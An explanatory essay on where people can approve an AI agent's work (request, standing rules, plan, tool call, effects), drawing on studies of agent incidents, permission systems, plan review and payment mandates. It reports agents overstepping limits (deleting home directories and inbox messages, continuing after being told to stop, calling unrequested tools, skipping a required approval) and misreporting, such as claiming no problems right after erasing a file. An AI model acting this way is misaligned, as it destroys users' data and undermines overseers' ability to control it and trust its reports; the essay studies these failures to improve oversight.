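# Should people approve an AI agent's task, its plan or its actions?

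## What can a person approve when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and using tools over many steps. The tools may include a command line, a web browser or a connection to someone's email, and tasks range from fixing a bug to booking a table. Because agents act on real files and accounts, most products let a person approve some actions before they happen. Approval can come at several points between the person's request and the agent's last action. A person can catch different mistakes at each point, and each requires a different amount of attention.

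The mistakes can be serious. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's files, dated between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, including wiped drives and lost personal documents. The reports are more useful for identifying the ways agents go wrong than for estimating how often they do, which isn't possible from this collection because people don't report sessions that went well.

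### The agent loop

The model inside an agent only produces text. A separate program, the harness, runs the model's tool calls and can pause them for approval. A tool call is one action with its exact arguments, such as a payment or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, some instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which chooses its next step based on the result. A turn, meaning everything the agent does in response to one message, can contain hundreds of tool calls.

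A person can approve a call after the model issues it and before the harness runs it. A pause at that point prevents the call from running, whereas a model may not follow an instruction to stop. Zhong and colleagues attribute 56 of their reports partly to models that failed to follow users' instructions. The harness controls whether a shell command starts, but whatever the command does once it is running happens outside the harness.

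A plan is also just text the model writes. Codex has one tool for updating the plan and another for running commands, and the loop as Bolin describes it has no step that compares the commands with the plan.

### Five things to approve

The earliest thing a person can approve is the request, which the user makes in their own words before the agent has looked at anything. Sending the request counts as approving it. The request usually leaves out whatever the user takes for granted.

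A standing rule sets in advance whether an agent may take a whole class of actions, may not, or must ask first. It may have been written months before the request, by the user, an employer's administrator or the company behind the harness. Zhong and colleagues counted about 120 built-in rules for shell commands in Codex and 10 in OpenCode, another coding agent. Users can also add their own rules. In Codex, they can allow commands that begin a certain way, forbid them, or have Codex ask each time. People also create rules in the middle of work, sometimes without much thought. One Codex prompt that Zhong and colleagues reproduce offers the answer "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i", which refers to a command that rewrites files in place. Choosing that answer approves the current edit and creates a rule that covers later ones.

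The plan is the agent's description of the steps it intends to take, shown to the person before it takes them. It usually appears after the agent has explored the relevant files or web pages, so it can be more specific than the request. Because the agent's model writes the plan, the person is reading the system's forecast of its own actions.

A person can also approve the call itself, which exists in final form only just before it runs. The model writes this text too, but the call may run code that somebody else wrote. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever the file `setup.py` contains. In another of their examples, an agent builds a project that depends on a malicious package. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the package reads the user's login key for other machines. Some calls contain all their code,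 so a person can in principle read everything that will run.

Effects are what a call changes or discloses in the world, as distinct from the text of the call. They exist only once the call has run, either on the real files or on a copy kept separate until someone accepts the changes (staging). Ideally, the person reads an automatic record of which files changed and how. The agent's own closing message is a poor substitute. Among reports of harm that recorded the agent's reaction, Zhong and colleagues found that 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened and 11% gave a false account. One agent erased a file and right afterward reported that no problems had occurred.

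### Authorising and checking for error

A person can use an approval to authorise what they want done, and to catch errors by checking that a particular action does what they want. Someone who signs a cheque does both at once, because the amount is written on the cheque. With an AI agent, a person can do one without the other.

A person can fully authorise an outcome without anyone checking the agent's command for errors. In one incident that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. In a shell, a tilde that isn't quoted or escaped stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. Firmer authorisation to delete the file would not have prevented the error.

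An action can also work exactly as the agent intended and still overreach, meaning that it goes beyond what the user's request authorised. Another user asked for a file somewhere in a project, and the agent searched the entire home directory. In Zhong and colleagues' count, 76 reports involved a wrong goal, 50 a wrong scope and 27 incorrect use of a tool, with some reports in more than one group. These numbers are approximate because an AI agent did much of the labelling, which the researchers then reviewed. Still, misjudging what the user wanted seems to be much more common than misusing a tool.

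Some products already treat the user's request as sufficient authorisation for a tool call. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested the Claude chatbot with a permission set to "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft without asking for approval, and when they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. This is defensible as authorisation, at least for a draft, but it meant that no person had looked at the action before it happened.

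### One request through all five stages

In an invented example, a developer whose disk is nearly full tells an agent, "Free up disk space by removing old build files." Build files are normally safe to delete because the computer can generate them again from source code. The agent finds a script in the project, `cleanup.sh`, whose opening comment describes it as removing builds older than 30 days. The agent proposes a plan to delete builds older than 30 days and then report the space recovered. It then issues the call `bash scripts/cleanup.sh`.

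The script deletes the old builds. It also follows links, and one old build folder links to a folder of test data elsewhere in the project. The script deletes the test data too, which has no other copy.

Rereading the request would not have helped, because nothing in it indicates that the agent would delete test data. The deletion was overreach, since the developer wanted old build files gone and test data is not a build file.

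The effect of a standing rule depends on what it matches. A rule to ask before any command that begins with `rm`, the usual delete command, does not apply to this call, which begins with `bash`. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in 52 reports, where the filters matched the text of commands even though many different texts can produce the same deletion. A rule protecting the test data folder itself would have worked if the developer had thought to write it and something below the harness had enforced it on every program.

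The plan sounds right, and the model hid nothing, since it did not know about the link. The call matches the plan. To catch the error in the call, the developer would have to open the script, notice that it follows links, and know that one of the build folders contains a link. A list of effects would show several hundred deleted files under `testdata/`, and the developer could see the problem without knowing shell scripts. But if the script has already deleted the real files, the list can only explain the loss.

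Suppose instead that there is no link, but a customer still runs a build from five months ago and the developer needs to keep it. The request covers that build, since it is certainly old. The command doesn't mention age. The plan is the first place where "old" is given a number, "older than 30 days", and reading it may well remind the developer of the customer. The agent has not made a mistake in any ordinary sense, because the developer knew about the customer and the agent didn't.

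In a last variation, the agent writes its own command instead of using the script. The old builds are all in the folder `builds/old`, but the agent types `rm -r builds/ old`, with a stray space. The shell reads this as two targets and deletes the whole `builds` folder, including the new builds. The plan had no mistakes, but anyone who reads shell commands could see the mistake in the call.

| What the person reads | Linked test data deleted | Needed old build deleted | Stray space in the command |
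|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No sign | No sign | No sign |
| Standing rule | Helps only if it protects the data folder | Helps only if it protects that build | A rule on `rm` can force a prompt |
| Plan | No sign | "Older than 30 days" is a clear cue | No sign |
| Call | Hidden in the script and the link | Hidden in the script | Visible to a reader of shell commands |
| Effects | Obvious | One line in a long list | Obvious |

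### Catch rate and false refusal rate

The table covers what a person could see at each stage. Two basic rates help measure whether people do see it. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions shown to them that they refuse. Their false refusal rate is the share of legitimate actions shown to them that they refuse. Suppose four reviewers each see the same 1,000 calls, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are legitimate.

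| Reviewer | Harmful calls refused (of 20) | Legitimate calls refused (of 980) | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 20 | 980 | 100% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 490 | 50% | 50% |
| Reads with care | 15 | 49 | 75% | 5% |

Without reading anything, a reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything, or a false refusal rate of zero by approving everything. A reviewer who refuses at random will, on average, have a catch rate equal to their false refusal rate. So a catch rate of 50% might reflect a good deal of skill or none, and we need the false refusal rate to know which.

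The catch rate and the false refusal rate can mislead even when reported together. Of the 64 calls the careful reader refused, 49 were legitimate, or about three in four. The false refusal rate was only 5%, but legitimate calls far outnumber harmful ones in this example. Both rates also leave out calls that never reached the reviewer. If a standing rule had let 12 of the 20 harmful calls run unseen, and the careful reader had caught 6 of the other 8, the catch rate would still be 75%, but 14 harmful calls would have run.

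Rates from different stages are hard to compare for a related reason. In the original disk-space case, deleting builds older than 30 days is a legitimate plan that leads to a harmful call. A study of plan review would score the developer's approval of the plan as correct, while a study of call review would score approval of the harmful call as a miss.

### How current agents ask

Coding agents offer the widest choice. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the settings of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In Manual mode, the user must approve most file edits, shell commands and network connections. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan, and the user then chooses between reviewing each edit and continuing with fewer prompts. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Auto mode is now the default on Pro, Max and Team subscriptions,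 while Enterprise subscriptions start in Manual. Many subscribers will therefore see few routine prompts unless they change the setting.

Codex relies more on a sandbox, which typically limits commands to the current project folder and blocks network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the standard preset, Codex works inside the sandbox without asking, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. Those requests go to the user by default, though the user can send many of them to a reviewing model.

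Browser agents use plans more. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user reviews a plan and clicks a button to start. The agent aims to ask again before steps such as sending a message or submitting a form, and may hand the browser back to the user to complete a payment. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two versions of manual approval. In the older side panel, the user approves a plan that names the websites Claude may visit. In the newer panel, there is no plan. Claude asks before each action, and the user can choose to allow everything on that website. The newer panel defaults to automatic approval.

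Desktop agents tend to ask about access. OpenAI's Codex asks before it uses each new program on a computer and offers an "Always allow" option, though it may ask again before a sensitive or disruptive action. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from Anthropic, asks about an effect when it requests the explicit permission it needs to permanently delete any file.

One company's products can have different approval rules for the same action. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions and opened Gmail freely.

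Codex and Claude Code would also handle the disk-space request differently. Codex in its standard preset would run `cleanup.sh` without asking, since the script and the test data are both inside the project folder. Claude Code in Manual mode would show the developer the one-line call. Claude Code also has a mode that accepts file edits automatically and lets some commands run without a prompt, including `rm` within the project folder but not scripts. In that mode, the developer would be asked to approve `bash scripts/cleanup.sh`, whose text shows nothing wrong, but `rm -r builds/ old` would run without a prompt even though the error is visible in the command.

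## Is it enough to approve the request, or rules set in advance?

In the disk-space example, rereading the request would not have caught any of the three errors. People still have good reasons to approve only the request, or set a standing rule, and then let the agent work. They know what they want, and they can judge their own words more easily than a shell command or an agent's plan. They also decide only once, at a moment they choose, instead of each time a prompt interrupts them. A rule can refer to things anybody understands, such as spending money or deleting files, even when the agent's tools have technical names.

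Some choices also depend on the user. Michael and Roesner give the example of a company that lets its agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would be too strict for a customer who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for one who never wants an agent to send those details. Each customer could solve the problem by setting one rule of their own.

Approving the request or a set of rules is enough only if the person's words cover whatever comes up later, something makes the agent follow them, and the person is willing to decide in advance.

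### What a request leaves open

Suppose someone asks an agent to get them to the airport and tidy up their travel plans. The request leaves the scope of the job unclear, for instance whether tidying up includes deleting old documents. It also leaves the means open, so the agent might read the person's bank transactions to work out a budget. The agent may also add extras the person didn't ask for, such as travel insurance, because they seem helpful.

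*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents go beyond a request when their tools give access to private data. Its benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. For every request, it specifies the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the user's literal words. "Check my balance", for example, needs only one call to fetch the balance, but an agent might also fetch the transaction history, the savings account or the card details.

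All seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested called more tools than necessary, averaging between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many as they needed. The wording of the request mattered most. The researchers compared precise, moderate and vague versions of each request, all of which required the same minimum set of tools. Precise requests produced almost no extra calls, while vague ones led the models to call about 2.7 times as many tools as they needed. Extra calls also increased with the number of available tools, up to about 24 tools, and then levelled off.

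They explain the pattern with a simple model of the decision. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the task needs a particular tool, *m* the loss from skipping a tool that the task needs, and *e* the loss from calling one that it doesn't. The expected loss is *p* × *m* from skipping the tool and (1 − *p*) × *e* from calling it, so calling it is better when *p* is greater than *e* / (*e* + *m*). If missing a tool is four times as bad as an extra call, this threshold is 1/5. The agent then calls any tool with more than a 20% chance of being needed, which includes many tools when the request is vague.

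Zhang and colleagues offer this as a way to organise their results and don't claim that it describes what happens inside the models. It does fit another of their findings. Telling the models to restate the user's intent before acting didn't reduce their extra calls, so misunderstanding the request is probably not the main cause.

A call can be extra by this literal standard and still be welcome. Human annotators judged 340 of the extra calls:

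| Wording of the request | Wanted | Neutral | Unwanted | Extra calls judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 15.6% | 20.5% | 63.9% | 205 |
| Moderate | 7.6% | 13.3% | 79.0% | 105 |
| Precise | 0.0% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 30 |
| All | 11.8% | 17.0% | 71.2% | 340 |

A precise request leaves little for the agent to guess, so the extra calls it makes are nearly always unwanted, although this is based on a small sample of 30 calls. After a vague request, some of the extra calls do things the person would probably have asked for next. Even so, the annotators wanted fewer than one in six of them, and vague requests accounted for more than half of all the unwanted calls.

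One remedy is to tell the agent exactly which tools it may use. Zhang and colleagues tried this by listing the permitted tools in the prompt. With an exact list, the models made almost no extra calls and still called 95% of the tools the task needed. When the list included unnecessary tools, extra calls rose roughly in proportion to the number of tools added. But to write an exact list, the user would have to know in advance which tools the task needs, and working that out is part of what people delegate to an agent.

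### How a rule becomes an enforced limit

What the user writes restrains the agent only if something enforces it. Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and divided the process into three steps. The user specifies a permission, the system derives an internal policy from it, and something enforces that policy while the agent runs.

A user might write, "Only send my passport details to airlines." The system has to turn this into a test, perhaps a list of airline websites and some way to recognise passport details, and apply it before each call runs. The user may have meant to include a travel agency, the list may omit an airline, or the agent may have a route to the internet that the test doesn't cover.

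The proposals differ in how much work they require from the user. Five require none, because an AI model predicts the permissions from the request and its context. Six let the user write ordinary sentences. Others offer a fixed choice such as always, once or never, and a few require structured rules or even code. All the commercial agents except ChatGPT's agent mode offered fixed choices.

In about half of the proposals, an AI model derives at least part of the policy, either by translating what the user wrote or by guessing what the user would want. This saves effort, but it brings back the problem of the vague request, because the user approves a sentence and the system enforces a model's interpretation of it. Nine of the proposals can apply the user's choice exactly as given, which avoids misinterpretation but requires the user to express the choice in terms the system can check.

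For enforcement, 12 proposals use fixed code, ask the user during the task, or both. Several others rely on a second model's judgement or on checking code that a model writes. One relies on the agent's own effort to comply, and Michael and Roesner put Claude Cowork partly in the same category. None of the 21 proposals combines little work for the user, a formally defined policy and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model.

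An instruction given only in words is a best-effort safeguard, because the harness will still run a forbidden call if the model issues one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

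Fixed enforcement doesn't help if the derived policy is wrong. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything". An AI model labels what each tool can do, based on the tool's name, description and list of inputs. Ordinary code then applies the user's rules to those labels. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's main label matched the human one for 90% of the tools, and its complete set of labels matched for 69%. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program let through 14% of the tools that should have been off limits and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

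Yan deliberately included tools that are hard to label, so these error rates may be higher than in ordinary use. But the program also gives each tool a single label regardless of how it's used, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a general-purpose tool from a dangerous one. Yan concludes that this kind of labelling isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

People may also want to change a rule later. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users alter or withdraw a permission. Commercial agents generally did better, but Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw access to a folder after granting it. A new session started without the permission, but a reopened session still had it.

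### What people chose when they wrote the rules

Yan also tested whether people are better protected when they write their own rules. In August 2026, Yan recruited adults in the United States who did not work in the software industry, and analyzed data from 113 of them. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions while it managed email and a calendar, got the user to the airport and finished the travel plans.

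The day's stated goals required 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach. The assistant tried to call the airport to confirm the flight, add $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, post publicly about the trip, read recent bank transactions and read private messages.

Each participant used one of three designs. In one, they allowed or denied every action. In another, a model reviewer allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. These rules then applied to the day's actions. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

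| | Approve every action | Model review | Self-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The self-written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all required actions went ahead in every design. Rules cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action. They saved only about 13 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although a person who kept the same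 rules for weeks would not have to spend time writing them again.

Even in the most protective design, participants missed about two in five overreach actions. They saw every action, caught about 60% of the overreach and wrongly refused about 6% of the required work, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. In the design with a model reviewer, the reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to people, so people made the final decision on every one there too.

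The rules did so little because most of them postponed the decision. The 35 participants wrote 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114 of them, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They faced 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31, and the "allow" rules let 15 run. The "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who refused 66 and approved 133. In all, 148 overreach actions went ahead, most of them with a participant's approval.

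There were sensible reasons to choose "ask". A rule about spending money can't separate the ride that the user asked for from the lounge pass that they didn't, and the few "never" rules blocked 11 required actions along with the overreach. But these reasons don't explain why only 10 participants chose "never" for private information, while 23 chose "ask". Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. Participants didn't know what would come up that day, and they may have wanted to leave the decision until later.

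Participants approved 40% of the overreach prompts when they saw every action, 46% with model review and 67% under their own rules. The higher rate under rules is hard to explain because the comparison is not randomised. People who wrote rules saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. Someone who strongly objected to an agent reading private messages could choose "never" and would then not be counted.

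That selection can't explain the whole gap. Of all 245 overreach actions, including those the rules handled automatically, 60% went ahead, compared with 40% among people who approved every action. The people with rules don't seem to have rushed, either. They took about nine seconds per prompt, compared with about eight for people who approved every action, although the two groups saw different mixes of actions.

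Yan assigned only the first group of people to designs at random, and later recruited more people just for the rules design, which had fewer participants. The later recruitment doesn't seem to have produced the result, because the gap between rules and approving everything was larger, at 25 points, among the 94 people from the first group who remained in the analysis. However, only 16 of those 94 had written rules.

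I would be more cautious about calling every approval a mistake.

Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a user who approves such an action may have decided they want it. All 31 people whose rules led to a prompt about calling the airport approved the call, which few people would mind. It is more worrying that 17 out of 23 people let the assistant read private messages.

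Some evidence also suggests that the approvals didn't match what people had wanted beforehand. Before the simulated day, all participants answered questions about similar actions. The people with rules later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take. The earlier questions made clear that the user hadn't asked for the action, while the descriptions in the prompts, such as "Read your private messages", did not. This difference in wording may have affected people's answers, but the study didn't test this. Participants also had no real money or data at stake, so they may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own accounts.

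Participants reported feeling in control in all three designs, with no reliable difference between the designs. So a person who has written four rules may not notice that they block very little. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to recipients the user has repeatedly approved but still requires approval for new ones.

### Approving a described purchase or an exact one

Narrow rules are easier to write for payments, because a purchase has a seller, an item and a price. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents, and working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, are continuing to develop it. A user authorises a purchase by signing a mandate. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, lets the user do this at two levels.

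A closed mandate covers one exact checkout. The merchant signs the details of the order, and the user sees and approves them. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent may complete while the user is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100".

To create an open mandate, the agent works out what the user wants, drafts the conditions, and must repeat back to the user what it expects to buy. The user then reviews the conditions on a screen that no AI model controls, confirms their identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs. When the agent later finds a suitable offer, it signs a closed mandate itself and submits both mandates. The merchant checks the order against the conditions on items and sellers, and the company that supplies the payment credentials checks it against the conditions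 on payment. AP2 requires deterministic code for these checks, even if the merchant uses an AI model for other things.

This addresses two of the weaknesses in other permission systems. The user approves the derived policy as well as the sentence the agent derived it from, and parties other than the agent enforce the policy. The shopping agent can misunderstand the user, but the checks should stop it from spending $150 under a $100 limit.

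The conditions still have to capture what the user meant. AP2 defines conditions for the acceptable items and sellers, the price, the payment method, the date, and the frequency and total cost of repeated purchases. Another example in the AP2 documentation is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2 defines a condition for the price limit but none for distance from the stage. The agent would have to turn "close" into a list of acceptable tickets, and the user would have to notice if the list was wrong. Developers can define new types of condition, and a merchant who is unsure what the user wants can have the user come back to confirm the purchase.

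Card companies face a similar problem, because merchants and banks don't normally receive a record of what a customer told an agent to do. EMVCo, a technical body for card payments, is developing a way to share that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

An exact checkout can also contain something the user never thought to make a condition. The sample order in AP2's documentation includes a return policy, but the conditions AP2 defines don't mention returns. A user who signed an open mandate for shoes under $100 could end up with a pair they can't return. They could notice this if they approved the exact checkout, but they would have to be available when the price dropped.

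## Do people find the faults in an agent's plan?

A plan is more specific than a standing rule, and a person can approve it once instead of approving each command or purchase. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that the company added plan mode to Claude Code because a task may need dozens of actions, and users sometimes tune out when they have to approve each one. With a plan, they read the overall strategy in ordinary language and make one decision about it before the agent edits anything. xAI's *Plan Mode*, a guide to a similar feature in another coding agent, recommends planning when requirements are unclear or a change is far-reaching, and skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes.

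These advantages depend on people noticing when a plan is wrong.

### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people. Each worked through six tasks with a simulated assistant, which wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into one tool call. The plans for exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a TV repair each had a fault, while those for setting alarms, booking flights and arranging a trip to Japan were correct. People in a pilot study had rated the three tasks with faulty plans as riskier than the other three.

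The researchers varied people's involvement in planning and in execution separately. About half the participants could edit the plan, while the rest had to use it as written. Within each half, some let the assistant run on its own, and others checked every call and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. In the table below, the first number in each pair is for people who let the assistant run and the second is for people who checked its calls.

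| Task | Fault in the plan | Score as written | Score when people could edit | Trusted the plan as written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | Two transactions in one step | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 89% / 80% |
| Credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 79% / 89% |
| TV repair | A last step that no tool could carry out | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 90% / 97% |
| Alarms | None | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 94% / 97% |
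| Flights | None | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 87% / 84% |
| Japan trip | None | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 81% / 81% |

The people who couldn't edit are the best test, because they all judged the same plans. On average, about 13% of them distrusted a plan, whether it was faulty or correct. If distrust had counted as refusal, they would have done no better than refusing plans at random. Participants had no button for refusing a plan, and some might have taken a real refusal more seriously. But the faulty plans were for the riskier tasks, which should have made people more suspicious of them.

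Editing didn't improve people's judgement either. In all four groups, people's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, and anyone who trusted all six original plans would have been right exactly half the time. Trust in the finished result was right about 65% of the time, again with no significant difference between groups. He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible, with a clear structure and most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

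### Why editing repaired one plan and damaged others

The next table gives the share of runs that ended with a correct outcome.

| Task | No involvement | Checked calls | Could edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
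| Japan trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Being able to edit the plan significantly improved outcomes for the currency task and significantly worsened them for the alarm task. The currency plan put buying euros and selling dollars under one main step. Since the assistant made only one call per step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants could fix this by splitting the step in two, but most didn't.

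The three correct plans already had the top score, so no edit could raise it. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They used the button for deleting a step 394 times, the one for adding a step 183 times and the one for splitting a step 126 times. Some participants found the plans too detailed, but the assistant took the details of its calls from those steps. He and colleagues don't trace each bad edit to a cause, but someone tidying a correct plan could easily have removed information that the assistant needed. The averages may understate the damage slightly, because the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three poor plans.

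Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking calls increased effort. People were less confident about the stages they took part in. The researchers paid those who did both for 10 minutes more than the expected 30.

In one respect, this was a hard test of plan review, because all three faults concerned the fit between the plan and the assistant's tools. "Buy euros, then sell dollars" looks right to anyone who doesn't remember the rule about one call per step, even though the tutorial had explained it. The credit card plan was faulty but still led to a correct outcome in most runs, so trusting it was not unreasonable. Participants were also carrying out somebody else's tasks, so they lacked the kind of private knowledge that helps the developer in the disk-space example, where "older than 30 days" reminds the developer of a customer.

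The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. Agents have improved greatly since then, and some now work for hours on large tasks, so these success rates are a poor guide to current products. The finding about trust may hold for longer, since better models are likely to write even more convincing plans.

Asking people questions about a plan may not be enough to help them find its faults. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged plans that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and some did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

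None of the question formats led people to miss significantly fewer faults than the control group did. People who considered assumptions missed the fewest, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group. That result is uncertain, because the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the control group in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Participants also saw a finished draft with the same fault as the plan, so they weren't judging the plan alone.

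### Why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans

Product data look more encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of the permission prompts. The company takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely, and suspects that they approve many permission prompts reflexively.

People would reject plans more often than prompts if they read plans more closely, but also if they read both with equal care, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose a user objects to 3% of an agent's individual choices, whether in a prompt or a plan. If a plan contains 16 independent choices and the user rejects it over any one objection, they will reject 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, of plans. Real choices aren't independent or equally important, but the example shows that the two rejection rates can't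 be compared directly. The prompts also include many commands that only list files or run tests, which people rarely have a reason to refuse. And people tend to use plan mode for unclear or far-reaching work, where there is more to disagree about.

Anthropic doesn't define a rejected plan. Claude Code users can approve a plan, or they can choose "No, keep planning" and describe what to change, according to Anthropic's documentation. If each "keep planning" counts as a rejection, a developer who accepts the third version of a plan has rejected two plans and approved one. They may have found two faults, or decided after seeing the plan that they wanted something else. The figure could also miss some faults that people found, because users can correct a plan in a text editor and then approve it.

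To measure how well developers find faults, researchers would need to know which plans were faulty. Developers may do better than the participants in He and colleagues' experiment, since they know their own projects and can ask for a revision with a single sentence. The 39% does show that users often say no to a plan, so they don't treat approval as a formality. Those refusals matter for authorisation even when the plan had no mistake.

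### How developers plan with agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. For these developers, planning was more like writing a document with the agent than inspecting a finished one. They went through several drafts, questioned the agent's choices and told it which of several workable approaches to take. One sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code himself and gave it to the agent as part of the plan.

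Developers also divided large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, which left the agent fewer decisions to make. One agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project and then, hours later, made a different one elsewhere. The developer using it learned from this not to leave an agent alone.

Developers found it hard to know how much detail to give an agent. One imagined telling an agent to plan a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent might write code that always stops at T, when the program needs a setting for how long to stop. People often leave out requirements such as security because they seem obvious, but explaining too much can take more time than the agent saves.

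Developers put this effort into plans partly to reduce the work of reviewing code afterwards. Several then treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One looked at the plan and the result and said he didn't care what happened in between. Few watched the agents work. These developers were heavy users who mostly gave agents small tasks, and interviews can't show how often this shortcut fails. But when developers rely on the plan this way, it matters whether the agent follows it.

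### How execution departs from the plan

Some choices depend on what the agent finds. Anthropic gives the example of an agent submitting receipts from a business trip. The company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit, and the agent has no information on what the limit is or what other rules apply. It asks whether it may look up the expense policy, then adjusts its plan. The user couldn't have approved this step at the start because nobody knew it would be necessary.

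The Japan trip task in He and colleagues' experiment failed at a similar point. In the plan, the assistant would show the user some itineraries and ask them to choose one. When the assistant ran on its own, it chose one itself, usually one that didn't fit the request. People who checked the calls could correct it, so their success rate on this task was much higher.

Other steps are too vague to check. The flight-booking plan included "Select a suitable outbound flight" without defining "suitable". The agent then booked economy class, although neither the request nor the plan had mentioned a class. That was probably sensible, but the user could not have predicted it from the plan.

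A detailed plan doesn't guarantee correct tool calls, either. The researchers looked at 717 cases in which the plan had the top score, and about a third of them (235) still ended with a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the assistant chose the right tools but gave at least one of them a wrong argument, such as a date or an amount. In most of the others, it failed to produce a valid call. Current agents should make fewer of these errors, but people still won't be able to see the remaining ones by reading the plan.

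An agent may also skip, reorder or add steps. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with four models. The agent's standard instructions contained an unenforced plan with four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and test the fix.

They scored each run by multiplying three fractions and taking the cube root. The fractions measure the share of planned phases that occurred, the share that occurred in the right order, and how far the agent avoided adding other phases. If the agent finds the code, fixes it and stops, it has completed two of the four planned phases, both in order, and added none. The run's score is (½ × ½ × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

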